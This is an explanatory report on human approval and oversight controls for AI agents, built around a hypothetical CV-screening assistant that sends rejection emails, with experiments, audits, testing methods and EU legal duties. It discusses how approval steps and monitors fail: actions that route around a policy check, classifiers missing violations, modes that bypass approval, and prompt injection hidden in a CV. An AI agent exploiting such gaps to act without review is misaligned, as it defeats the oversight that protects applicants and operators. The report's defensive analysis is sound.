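1. **The path included the right approval.** The steps that the assistant actually took must include the approval that the plan requires for that path.
2. **The policy and ledger match.** The recruiter must have decided under the versions fixed at the start of the transaction.
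3. **The email is the approved one.** Its hash must match the hash in the approval. If the recruiter edited the email, the record must link the original, the edit and the final version.
4. **Any shortcut was valid.** If the system reused an earlier decision, the circumstances must be equivalent and the earlier reviewer's authority must still be sufficient. If an automatic rule took the decision, its own checks must have passed.

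If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the email. The company's rule for rejection emails already tied each review to one address and one text. Guarded commits also preserve what the recruiter saw, and they take the email credential away from the agent, which is probably the more valuable addition. The agent can then stop an email but can't send one by itself.

If the email server fails after the ledger has recorded the approval, the adapter retries with a key calculated from that record, so the server can recognise a duplicate. If an email goes out but the ledger has no record of it, the system blocks further actions on the same target or asks for a new review.

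Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of the design on existing records and artificial examples, but did not put it into use. Their checker for the first condition made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflow plans, some with a missing, wrong or incomplete approval step. They then rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions about code changes, translations and writing suggestions. In all 252,386 cases where the original text was available, the rebuilt version had the same hash as the original.

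They also measured how many reviews the system could have skipped by reusing earlier decisions or applying automatic rules, and how often the outcome would have differed from the recorded human decision.

| Past decisions | Reviews skipped through reuse alone | Reviews skipped through reuse and rules | Decisions that would have differed, with reuse and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes (33,056) | 0.9% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
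| Translations (236,532) | 16.8% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing suggestions (1,447) | 72.0% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

One rule, which let short, low-risk passages through without review, caused about half of the disagreement in translation. The outcome differed from the human decision in roughly 63% of the cases the rule added. The researchers used the ledger to trace the problem to that rule, which shows why such records are useful. A disagreement isn't necessarily an error, since two competent translators may choose different words.

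The evaluation shows that such records can be built and checked. It doesn't test whether an agent could get around the adapter or whether the design works better than existing approval systems. The public data contained nothing about reviewers' credentials, so that part of the fourth condition is untested on real cases. For the hiring assistant, reuse would save almost no work because no two CVs are the same. The researchers also acknowledge that a valid approval can still be a bad decision.

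### Reviewing 10,000 emails a month

If the assistant sends one decision email for each of 10,000 applications a month and recruiters spend two minutes approving each email, they will spend about 333 hours a month on approvals, equivalent to about two full-time jobs. If they instead review only the 3% of emails that are flagged and spend six minutes on each, the 300 reviews will take 30 hours.

However, nobody reads the other 9,700 emails. A flag usually marks something unusual, such as a page that wouldn't open or a score close to the cutoff. Application 4,117 might not raise any, because the assistant read the whole CV, gave it a low score and wrote a polite rejection. If the prompt penalises career gaps, it will do so for every carer who applies, and each rejection will look normal. The selective design is therefore weakest against systematic errors, which often matter most for fairness.

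Reviewing a random sample of unflagged emails would help find errors. Checking 100 a month at six minutes each would take another 10 hours. If 3% of the unflagged emails were wrong, the sample would very probably include at least one. The recruiter would still have to recognise the error, and a penalty for career gaps is hard to spot in a single CV.

Selective review also raises a legal problem, because software alone rejects most of the unsuccessful applicants and the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with such significant effects only in limited circumstances. A company that needs a person to decide every rejection can still use the flags to choose which cases deserve a six-minute review.

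### Whether reviewers catch errors

Both calculations assume that a recruiter who looks at a bad decision will notice it. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people screened CVs with help from a simulated AI. They chose candidates of different races at equal rates when the AI's recommendations were unbiased or absent. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The hiring assistant's situation is similar, which suggests that a recruiter who sees the score first may mostly confirm it.

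Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest recent experiment on approvals, though the company has a product to promote. In the experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A recruiter who approves an email every two minutes would reach 50 approvals in an hour and 40 minutes.

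People may be more careful at work than these figures suggest, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Still, 13.6% is so low that even a large correction would leave a serious problem, and low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session.

Everyday use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. They may still be reading them, since most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem willing to object when they have something substantial to judge. Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer.

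*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

Some of this behaviour has a more favourable interpretation. The Decoder describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved everything in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, which is a reasonable way to supervise software that works on one's own computer. It works less well for a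 rejection email, because the applicant may read it before anyone interrupts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust.

### When approval becomes a formality

Critics conclude that human approval often protects the company more than the applicant. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people see oversight as "a panacea". If a recruiter approves 230 emails a day and refuses almost none, the log will show a human decision for each, but the applicant gains very little. If something goes wrong, the company can blame the recruiter. On this view, approval that is only a formality can be worse than none, because it discourages the company from adding controls that work.

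The criticism is strong when people must approve every action. One solution is to ask them less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut approval requests by 84%. Software could also screen actions by risk and refer only the dangerous ones to a person. The paper found no product that did this, but Anthropic's auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026, comes close. A classifier reviews each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the 1,053 testers.

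*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) concludes from simulations that reducing the number of approval requests helps only if the remaining requests are the ones that matter. Choosing them is difficult for ordinary users. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants were asked to approve each action as it came up. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when asked. A company should therefore have specialists decide in advance which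 emails to hold, instead of leaving each recruiter to set their own preferences.

Better evidence also seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an agent's proposed actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one case, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file it had built from the raw invoices. The request looked harmless to anyone who didn't know how the file was made.

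| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| That, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it better may also have helped: the rate fell from 32.5% to 24.2%, but after adjustment the plausible range ran from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 4. The new display didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, and both groups approved 7 of 30 of these. Even so, the company could, at little cost, show recruiters the CV, the vacancy, any pages the assistant failed to read and the full text of the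 email.

For a rough calculation using these catch rates, suppose 200 of the hiring assistant's 10,000 emails are wrong. If recruiters read all 10,000 with only a short description and catch 45% of the errors, they stop 90 bad emails in 333 hours. If the flags pick out 120 of the 200, and recruiters with better evidence catch 76% of those, they stop 91 in 30 hours. This isn't a forecast, because the catch rates come from a different task and the 120 is invented. It probably overstates how many errors recruiters would catch by reading every email, since people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

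The third reply is to add reviewers who judge independently. The Act already requires this for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. It has no such rule for recruitment. If two recruiters each missed half of the errors, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would together miss only a quarter. But if both see the score of 41 before they read the CV, they will probably make many of the same mistakes. It would be better for the second recruiter to read the CV without the score and write down a decision before seeing the first recruiter's.

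The independent reviewer can also be a program. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, the danger of these commands was visible in their text, whereas an unfair rejection of a job applicant looks like a fair one, and a second language model may share the first one's bias against career gaps. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

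## Checking whether the controls are present and work

Suppose the company has written its rule for rejection emails, built an approval screen and set up its log. To find out whether applicants are now better protected, an auditor needs to ask four questions, each of which requires different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Example for rejection emails |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework offer the control? | Documentation and source code | The framework can hold a tool call until someone approves it |
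| Did the developer switch it on? | The code and settings of the running version | The policy engine has loaded the rule and runs it before the email tool |
| Does it cover every relevant action? | The control's log, compared with an independent record | Every rejection on the email server has a matching verdict |
| Does it reduce harm? | Outcomes with and without the control | Fewer applicants receive a wrong rejection |

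The evidence gets more expensive further down the table, and most published research concerns the first two rows.

### What 157 agent projects contain

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects on GitHub. The researchers searched for terms such as "AI agent" and "coding agent" and got 5,852 results, including duplicates. They kept projects that had at least 100 stars (a kind of public bookmark) in May 2026, used a language model, included a runnable program, and let the model take actions such as editing files.

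Reviewers then read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded where the agent could act, what safeguards limited it, what the tests covered, and which sequences of ordinary steps might lead to harm. They had to support every label with something in the project's files.

| Control or test | Projects, out of 157 |
|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation | at least 143 (91%) |
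| Sandboxing or other isolation | at least 107 (68%) |
| Permission or policy rules | at least 102 (65%) |
| Ordinary software tests | 137 (87%) |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 (61%) |
| Tests with prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 (5%) |

The first three figures are minimums because the paper counts these controls only among projects with a particular risk. The approval category is also broad. One project qualifies partly because its local programming interface requires an access token, which is quite different from a person reading an email before it is sent.

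In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to the assistant in, for example, a CV. Of the projects that the researchers judged to need a test for prompt injection, 97.8% had none. In 148 projects the model could run commands on the host computer, and 45 of those had no sandboxing. In 123 projects, the reviewers saw a possible way to bypass a check on an action by using another mode, such as an automatic one. They describe these as situations to review, not confirmed vulnerabilities.

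The study records which mechanisms are visible but doesn't measure whether they work. A project with a sandbox setting counts as having a sandbox even if the sandbox leaks or every user turns it off. The study may also miss controls that a hosting service supplies, because the project's files don't show them. The researchers didn't calculate how often reviewers agreed while they were developing the labels.

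Stars don't reliably indicate which projects people use. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (Zhang, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that the agent project AutoGPT gained 111,967 stars in one month but had fewer than 9 code contributors per 1,000 stars, compared with 41 for LangChain. The 157 projects may therefore differ a lot from the agents that companies run.

### Policy files and combined frameworks

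A policy file in a project doesn't prove that anyone enforces the policy. *An Empirical Study of Policy-as-Code Adoption in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foalem, Khomh and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub for nine policy-as-code tools, including Open Policy Agent and Cedar, and kept 399 projects after removing inactive ones and those with little following. Of these, 147 (37%) were tutorials, workshops, demonstrations or other documentation, and only 50 were applications. Six were machine-learning pipelines and one was an AI research project.

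The researchers also classified a sample of 373 policy files. A language model proposed categories, and people corrected them. Security accounted for 65.4% and compliance for 21.3%, and the rest covered cost, workflow and deployment. A typical rule checks that every cloud server has a label showing its purpose. The sample covers projects active in 2024, before Microsoft released its toolkit for agents, so the use of such policies in AI has probably grown since.

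Even a control that a developer has switched on may cover only part of an application, because so many agents combine frameworks. Among the most-starred quarter of the projects that Wang and colleagues studied, 96% used two or more, and a common pair was LangChain for the workflow and LlamaIndex for document search. (Some of the paper's other percentages need caution: it attributes 25.6% of reported difficulties to ending a task in one place and about 21.6% in another.)

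### Scoring autonomy from AutoGen code

A reviewer can also roughly measure how much freedom an agent has from its code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) presents a scoring method for AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which several agents work on a task by exchanging messages. Of the method's five attributes, two (actions and environment) concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. For most attributes, the reviewer finds a particular setting in the code and reads its value.

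| Attribute | What the scorer looks for | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | Applications at each level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Conversation only | Fixed tools | Any code the model writes | 0, 2, 8 |
| Environment | `use_docker`, `browser_config` | Isolated, with limited access | Isolated from the host computer | Open access to the host and the internet | 1, 2, 7 |
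| Orchestration | Limits on rounds and automatic replies | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | 2, 5, 3 |
| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | Always asks | Asks about ending the task | Never asks | 2, 1, 7 |
| Observability | Code for logs and displays | Dashboard or explanations | Logs only | No logs | 5, 5, 0 |

Three researchers tried this on the five most-starred projects that depended on AutoGen and five other applications they considered significant. Most of the ten could run arbitrary code and were scored as never consulting a person, although all of them kept some kind of log or display.

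The raters agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but the kappa for actions was only 0.30. Developers can add their own tools or bring in other frameworks, so AutoGen's settings may not show everything an agent can do. This is a serious weakness because what an agent can do largely determines how much harm it can cause.

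Most of the applications kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, but Composio consistently overrode the default of running code in an isolated container. If applications generally keep their framework's defaults, framework designers could improve many of them just by choosing safer defaults.

The code doesn't fully show how closely people supervise a system. An agent set to `ALWAYS` ask for human input may carry on after a delay if it also has an automatic reply. One agent may consult a person while others work unsupervised. The code also doesn't show whether the person understands the request. The three levels fit the hiring assistant poorly too, because it asks a recruiter only about rejection emails. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that a finer scale would have to consider which actions need approval. Such scores may also become outdated quickly. According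 to Wang and colleagues, AutoGen's version 0.4 had a completely new architecture that was incompatible with version 0.2.

### Actions that never reach the check

Testers can find the actions a control misses only by running the system and comparing the control's log with a separate record. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) made that record with a sensor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' access to files and networks. They identified 15 routes an agent's action can take, then had an agent framework carry out 15 actions that used four of those routes. The actions came from a script rather than a language model, so every run was the same.

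One setup combined an agent's own permission checks with a module from Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit that inspected traffic between the agent and its tools. This setup checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions, which included writing files and opening network connections directly, went ahead unchecked. ActPlane, a control inside the kernel, missed all seven tool calls and one of the other eight actions.

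Results for the remaining 11 routes come from analysing the designs, not from running them. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, which may still have made the wrong decision.

The hiring assistant can't run code, so it has fewer such routes, but it could still have one that nobody noticed. Suppose that saving a score below 50 sets an applicant's status in the recruitment database to "rejected", and the database then automatically emails the applicant. The assistant never calls its email tool, so the rule for rejection emails never runs. The company would find these emails by comparing the email server's records with the policy engine's verdicts.

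Developers' own tests often miss faults in the code that handles a model's output. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined this code in ten widely used agent systems. On average, the existing tests ran 44% of its lines. When the researchers planted small faults in the code, the tests caught an average of 33.6%, ranging from 3.6% to 70.9% across systems. The researchers also sampled 30 conditions that enforced a policy and found that tests had tried every outcome, such as both allowing and blocking an action, for only 15. Their test generator found 122 bugs in these systems, and developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the paper was submitted.

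### A test procedure for the hiring assistant

The company should start with unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. Its rule for rejection emails needs at least eight:

| Situation | Expected verdict |
|---|---|
| A receipt that matches the template | Allow |
| A rejection with a valid, unused review | Allow |
| A rejection with no review | Escalate |
| The latest review says "invite" | Escalate |
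| The reviewer isn't an authorised recruiter | Escalate |
| The email changed by one word after the review | Escalate |
| The assistant has already used the review | Escalate |
| The review database is offline | Deny |

Mutation testing, which deletes each condition from the rule in turn, can then show whether these eight tests detect the missing condition. Dai and colleagues recommend that every action with serious consequences have tests that fail when someone removes its control.

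Unit tests can pass even if nobody has connected the rule to the running assistant. Before each experiment, Toyoda and colleagues attempted an action the policy should deny, and continued only if the control blocked it and the denial appeared in the log. The company could run the same kind of check every morning by having the assistant try to send an unreviewed rejection to one of the company's own mailboxes. The log should show "escalate" and the mailbox should stay empty.

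To rehearse a stop, testers load 230 fictional applicants, direct the emails to a test server and stop the batch partway through. They check that the assistant halts in the safe state the company has defined. After a restart, they check that nobody has received two emails and that the assistant's list of recipients matches the server's. The gap between sending an email and logging it may last only milliseconds, and a manual stop could miss it, so testers should also run a version that deliberately crashes in that gap.

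A rehearsal should also include the people involved. If the assistant sends an email every two seconds and a recruiter takes 90 seconds to find someone with permission to stop it, 45 more emails go out.

**Reconstruction of past decisions.** Every three months, someone outside the team picks five recent rejections at random and tries to establish, using only the records, which prompt, model, tools and CV produced each score and who approved the email. Any question they have to ask a colleague points to a missing record. At least one of the five should date from just before or after a prompt change, when mistakes about versions are most likely. The tester then reruns each CV several times under the old configuration and checks whether the recorded score falls within the range of the new scores.

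**Retesting after a model update.** *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the main documents change. The company then accepts the update or goes back to the old version. *RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for comparing the two versions:

D = P(outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version).

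Suppose the company tests both versions on 500 fictional applications, and each invites 150 people to interview. The new version rejects ten people whom the old one invited and invites ten whom the old one rejected, so D is 20/500, or 4%. Someone should read those 20 cases, since the changes may be improvements. The company should also run the old version twice. If its outcomes differ between runs in 3% of cases, most of the 4% may be due to chance. D doesn't count changes that leave the outcome the same, such as a score that falls from 41 to 20 when both scores lead to rejection.

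Retesting only the cases in which the new model has low confidence would take less work, but it may miss cases that got worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates on six benchmarks and found that no single signal, including the model's confidence, reliably predicted which answers would get worse.

A company may also not know that anything has changed. In a small manual trial described in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security-related one the next. The paper's suspected cause is an unannounced change by the supplier, though ordinary randomness could also explain a single failure. Running the fixed set weekly, as well as after known updates, would help distinguish the two explanations.

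Testers need to examine the assistant's steps as well as its final answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that general testing tools such as PyTest have no built-in checks for execution paths. The company would have to write its own checks, such as one confirming that no test run opens the salary file and then emails an applicant.

### 1,307 alarms, of which 108 are real

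A rule that looks for a valid review makes few mistakes, but a classifier that judges whether an action seems improper makes many. Suppose a classifier checks all of the assistant's 120,000 actions a month, and 120 of them are violations. It catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

- real alarms: 0.90 × 120 = 108
- false alarms: 0.01 × 119,880 ≈ 1,199
- total: about 1,307

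Only about one alarm in 12 is real, even though the classifier sounds accurate. Checking the alarms at six minutes each would take a recruiter about 131 hours a month, and after eleven false alarms in a row, the recruiter could easily dismiss a real one.

Raising the catch rate to 99% would barely help, because about 91% of the alarms would still be false. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave about 228 alarms, nearly half of them real. The company should therefore work on false alarms first, perhaps by limiting the classifier to emails and other actions that are hard to reverse.

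The classifier also misses 12 violations a month, which are very hard to find afterwards because they are spread among about 118,700 unflagged actions, or roughly one in 9,900. A reviewer would have to read nearly 30,000 of these actions to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. Planting known violations in a test system is a much easier way to estimate the catch rate. If the classifier catches 90 out of 100, its true rate for violations of that kind is probably between 83% and 94%. The estimate won't cover kinds of violation that nobody planted.

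### What certification adds

In the checks described so far, the company tests itself. A certifier is an outsider who works from a fixed list and can reject the company's evidence. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a trial of a certification scheme that Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed with the Swiss certification company CertX. They drew on 38 laws, standards and guidance documents to write 139 objectives, with 260 ways for a company to show that it meets them. One objective is to define measures of the system's performance. To meet it, the company has to choose suitable measures, state the expected results and justify its choice.

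The company first assesses its system's risk, and the certifier checks that assessment. The scheme keeps its objectives in the project-management program Jira and uses MLflow and other tools to test a model automatically whenever its code or data changes. Certification could therefore cover later versions of the system too, since the company could rerun the technical tests after each update.

Forster and colleagues tried the technical tests on two image-recognition systems, neither of which was an agent. One classified skin lesions and the other detected vehicles on construction sites. The researchers found human oversight difficult to automate, and they say that language models will need new requirements and methods. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy, though both were planned. A rejected applicant could therefore learn very little from a certificate under this version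 about whether the hiring assistant had treated them fairly.

The trials show that assessors can carry out the technical part of the procedure on real systems. The paper says the trials also demonstrate the scheme's "effectiveness", but it doesn't compare certified systems with uncertified ones or count incidents.

### Whether controls reduce incidents

None of the surveys, experiments and trials described so far links a framework's controls to fewer incidents in real use. The closest evidence comes from laboratory tests. In one, AgentSpec's rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any hazardous task. Such results make it plausible that similar controls would prevent some harm in real use, but they don't show how much.

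Simply comparing companies' incidents wouldn't show whether the controls work. Careful companies may adopt more controls and also have fewer incidents for other reasons. Better logging can even make a company look worse, because it reveals incidents that other companies miss.

The hiring company could measure a new control's effect on its own applicants. Suppose 3% of its rejections are wrong and it hopes the control will halve that. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, independent recruiters would have to review about 1,500 random rejections from before the change and 1,500 from after it. At six minutes each, the reviews would take 300 hours. The evidence would be better if the company first introduced the control for a randomly chosen half of its vacancies, because a new model or a busy hiring season would then affect both halves.

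## Who is legally answerable for a framework's features

Suppose an update to the hiring company's agent framework contains a bug that lets some tool calls skip the approval step. By the time anyone notices, 230 applicants have received rejections that no recruiter reviewed. The company didn't write the faulty code, but under the EU AI Act it has to answer for the rejections. If the framework is open source, its makers probably owe the company nothing. LangGraph, for example, is supplied without warranty under the MIT licence, and the AI Act exempts most publishers of open-source tools from duties it places on other suppliers.

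### Duties along the supply chain

The company in the example both builds and uses the assistant. To separate the two roles, suppose it also licenses the assistant to a supermarket chain, which uses it to hire shop staff.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the open-source agent framework | Usually none | None, though the Act encourages them to document their tools |
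| Supplier of the language model | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data |
| Hiring company | Provider of a high-risk system | Meet Articles 9 to 15, assess the system's conformity, add the CE marking, register it in an EU database |
| Supermarket chain | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs, tell applicants about it |

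A framework's makers usually have no role under the Act because it defines an AI system as something that infers from its input how to generate outputs. An agent framework passes text to a model and runs tools, but it doesn't infer anything until someone connects a model to it. But volunteers who published a complete CV-ranking agent could be its provider, even if they charged nothing. An open-source licence wouldn't help them, because the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones (Osborne, 2025, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*).

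Suppliers of the most capable models have further duties, including managing risks from a model's autonomy and its use in agents. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model supplier can't fully anticipate risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools. For example, the supplier can test how often its model follows instructions, but it can't know that a low score in one company's recruitment database triggers an automatic email.

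A customer can also become a provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the supermarket chain would become one if it put its own name on the assistant (though a contract can allocate the duties differently) or modified it substantially. A business that bought a general office agent and set it to rank job applicants would also become a provider, because that changes the agent's intended purpose to a high-risk one.

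The original provider then has to help the new one. Since the 2026 amendment, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. However, Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk class if the provider's other materials point to high-risk uses. So a vendor that advertises its agent to recruiters would gain little from terms that forbid recruitment.

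### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

Article 25(4) applies to anyone who supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process that goes into a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements.

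The amendment added AI models to the list by name. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a policy paper from a Brussels think tank, already counted them as components. It also warns that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act suggest. The hiring assistant might use one company's framework, another's search library and a model accessed through a cloud reseller.

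An agreement with the language model's supplier could solve several of the hiring company's problems. The supplier could promise fixed, dated model versions, several months' notice before it retires a version, and a list of known failures. It could also keep old versions available for testing, so the company could rerun application 4,117 when the applicant complains in May about a score from March.

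Article 25(4) doesn't apply to people who make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model. PyTorch, MLflow, LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK all have open-source licences, so most of the widely used frameworks seem to be exempt. The makers of an exempt framework have no duty under Article 25(4) to include a log, an approval step or a policy check.

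It is unclear whether even a supplier outside the exemption has to add such features. It must agree with its customer on what the customer needs, and the word "capabilities" could cover an approval step. But a supplier that doesn't want to build one can decline the sale, so the pressure to add governance features comes mainly from customers who need them and are willing to choose another supplier.

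The European Commission's *Recital 89* page restates the exemption without giving a reason for it. (A recital is an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law.) It adds only that developers of open-source tools "should be encouraged" to adopt common documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets. These describe models and datasets, so they don't suit an agent framework well. A list of the actions that the framework's approval feature doesn't cover would be more useful to the hiring company.

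Because of the exception for general-purpose models, Article 25(4) would seem to require a written agreement even if the company downloaded an open-weight model from a developer who may never have heard of it, instead of paying a supplier. Yet Osborne explains that Article 53(2) frees developers of open-source models, other than those with systemic risk, from preparing documentation for the companies that build on them. A published licence and model card may be the closest thing to an agreement that most downloaders can get. The Commission has planned guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, and it would be useful for them to cover how the agreement requirement applies to downloaded models.

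### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, places duties on many toolmakers, but only for cybersecurity. It covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment.

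Under this law, a manufacturer is roughly a person or company that places a product on the market under its own name as part of a commercial activity. An open-source steward is an organisation that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use but does not place it on the market. GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024) explains that stewards can be businesses as well as foundations. PyTorch belongs to a foundation within the Linux Foundation, which fits the description of a steward well. The law does not cover an individual who publishes free software without monetising it.

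| | Manufacturer | Open-source steward |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Assess the risks and meet the law's security requirements, including secure default settings | Adopt and document a cybersecurity policy |
| Vulnerabilities | Handle them for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter | Encourage developers to handle and report them |
| Reporting | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability | The same, to the extent that the steward is involved in development |
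| Fines | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover | None |

Manufacturers must ensure that their products record relevant internal activity, such as access to data and changes to it, though users can opt out. This requirement resembles a governance feature, and it means a commercial agent framework might need some kind of log for security reasons, regardless of what the AI Act requires.

The law would help less with the bug that skipped the approval step. The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor has used without the system owner's permission. If an applicant triggered the bug with hidden text in a CV, a manufacturer that learned of it would have to report it. If the emails went out by accident, that duty wouldn't apply, even though the 230 applicants would be no better off.

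The hiring company may have duties of its own if the supermarket chain installs the assistant on the chain's computers, because the company is then the manufacturer of a software product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, explains that a manufacturer must exercise due diligence when it chooses and integrates open-source components, and that its product must comply as a whole, but that it isn't responsible for the separate compliance of each component.

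*European Commission guidance on the CRA*, an independent guide from cyberresilienceact.eu, says that a manufacturer may, under certain conditions, fix vulnerabilities only in the latest version if users can upgrade at no extra cost. A company that has stayed on an old version of a framework because its tests pass there may have to upgrade to get a security fix and then test everything again.

### Paid support, hosting and modified copies

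Many frameworks fall between volunteer projects and ordinary commercial products. A company may give the code away and earn money from support, hosting or an enhanced edition. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act treat these arrangements differently.

| Arrangement | Written agreement under Article 25(4) of the AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers publish a framework and earn nothing from it | Exempt | Outside the law, unless an organisation acts as steward |
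| A company publishes a free framework and sells optional support | Disputed | Probably a steward |
| A company sells an enterprise edition that customers install | Required | Manufacturer of that edition, usually steward of the free one |
| A company runs the framework for customers on its own servers | Required | Usually outside the law |
| The hiring company modifies a framework for its own use | No new supplier, so no new agreement | Outside the law, since it supplies nothing to others |
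| A consultancy sells a substantially modified copy | Required | Manufacturer |

The dispute over paid support comes from another recital. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, AI components provided for a price "or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the open-source exceptions. Monetisation includes, for example, providing technical support or other services related to the component, including through a software platform. Putting code in an open repository doesn't by itself count as monetisation, and there is an exception for transactions between microenterprises. Castro, in *The EU’s AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, concludes that any company that sells support for its open-source AI product loses the exemption.

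That conclusion may be too broad for Article 25(4). The article has no condition about money, and a recital can help interpret an article but can't override it. Recital 103 also leaves open whether selling support to one customer ends the exemption for everyone who uses the free version. Requiring an agreement only with paying customers would be more sensible, since the supplier already has a contract with them.

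The Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act is more lenient. Orrick reports that, under this guidance, offering separate support or consultancy doesn't by itself place free software on the market. The same support contract could therefore end a framework publisher's exemption under one EU law but not the other. The Commission approved the guidance in July 2026, but it isn't binding, and courts could disagree with it.

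By contrast, a hosted service needs an agreement under the AI Act even if all the code behind it is free, because the vendor doesn't publish the service itself under an open-source licence. The Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't cover software that customers only use remotely, but it can cover remote processing that a product on the customer's side needs in order to work, such as a hosted service that an installed agent can't run without.

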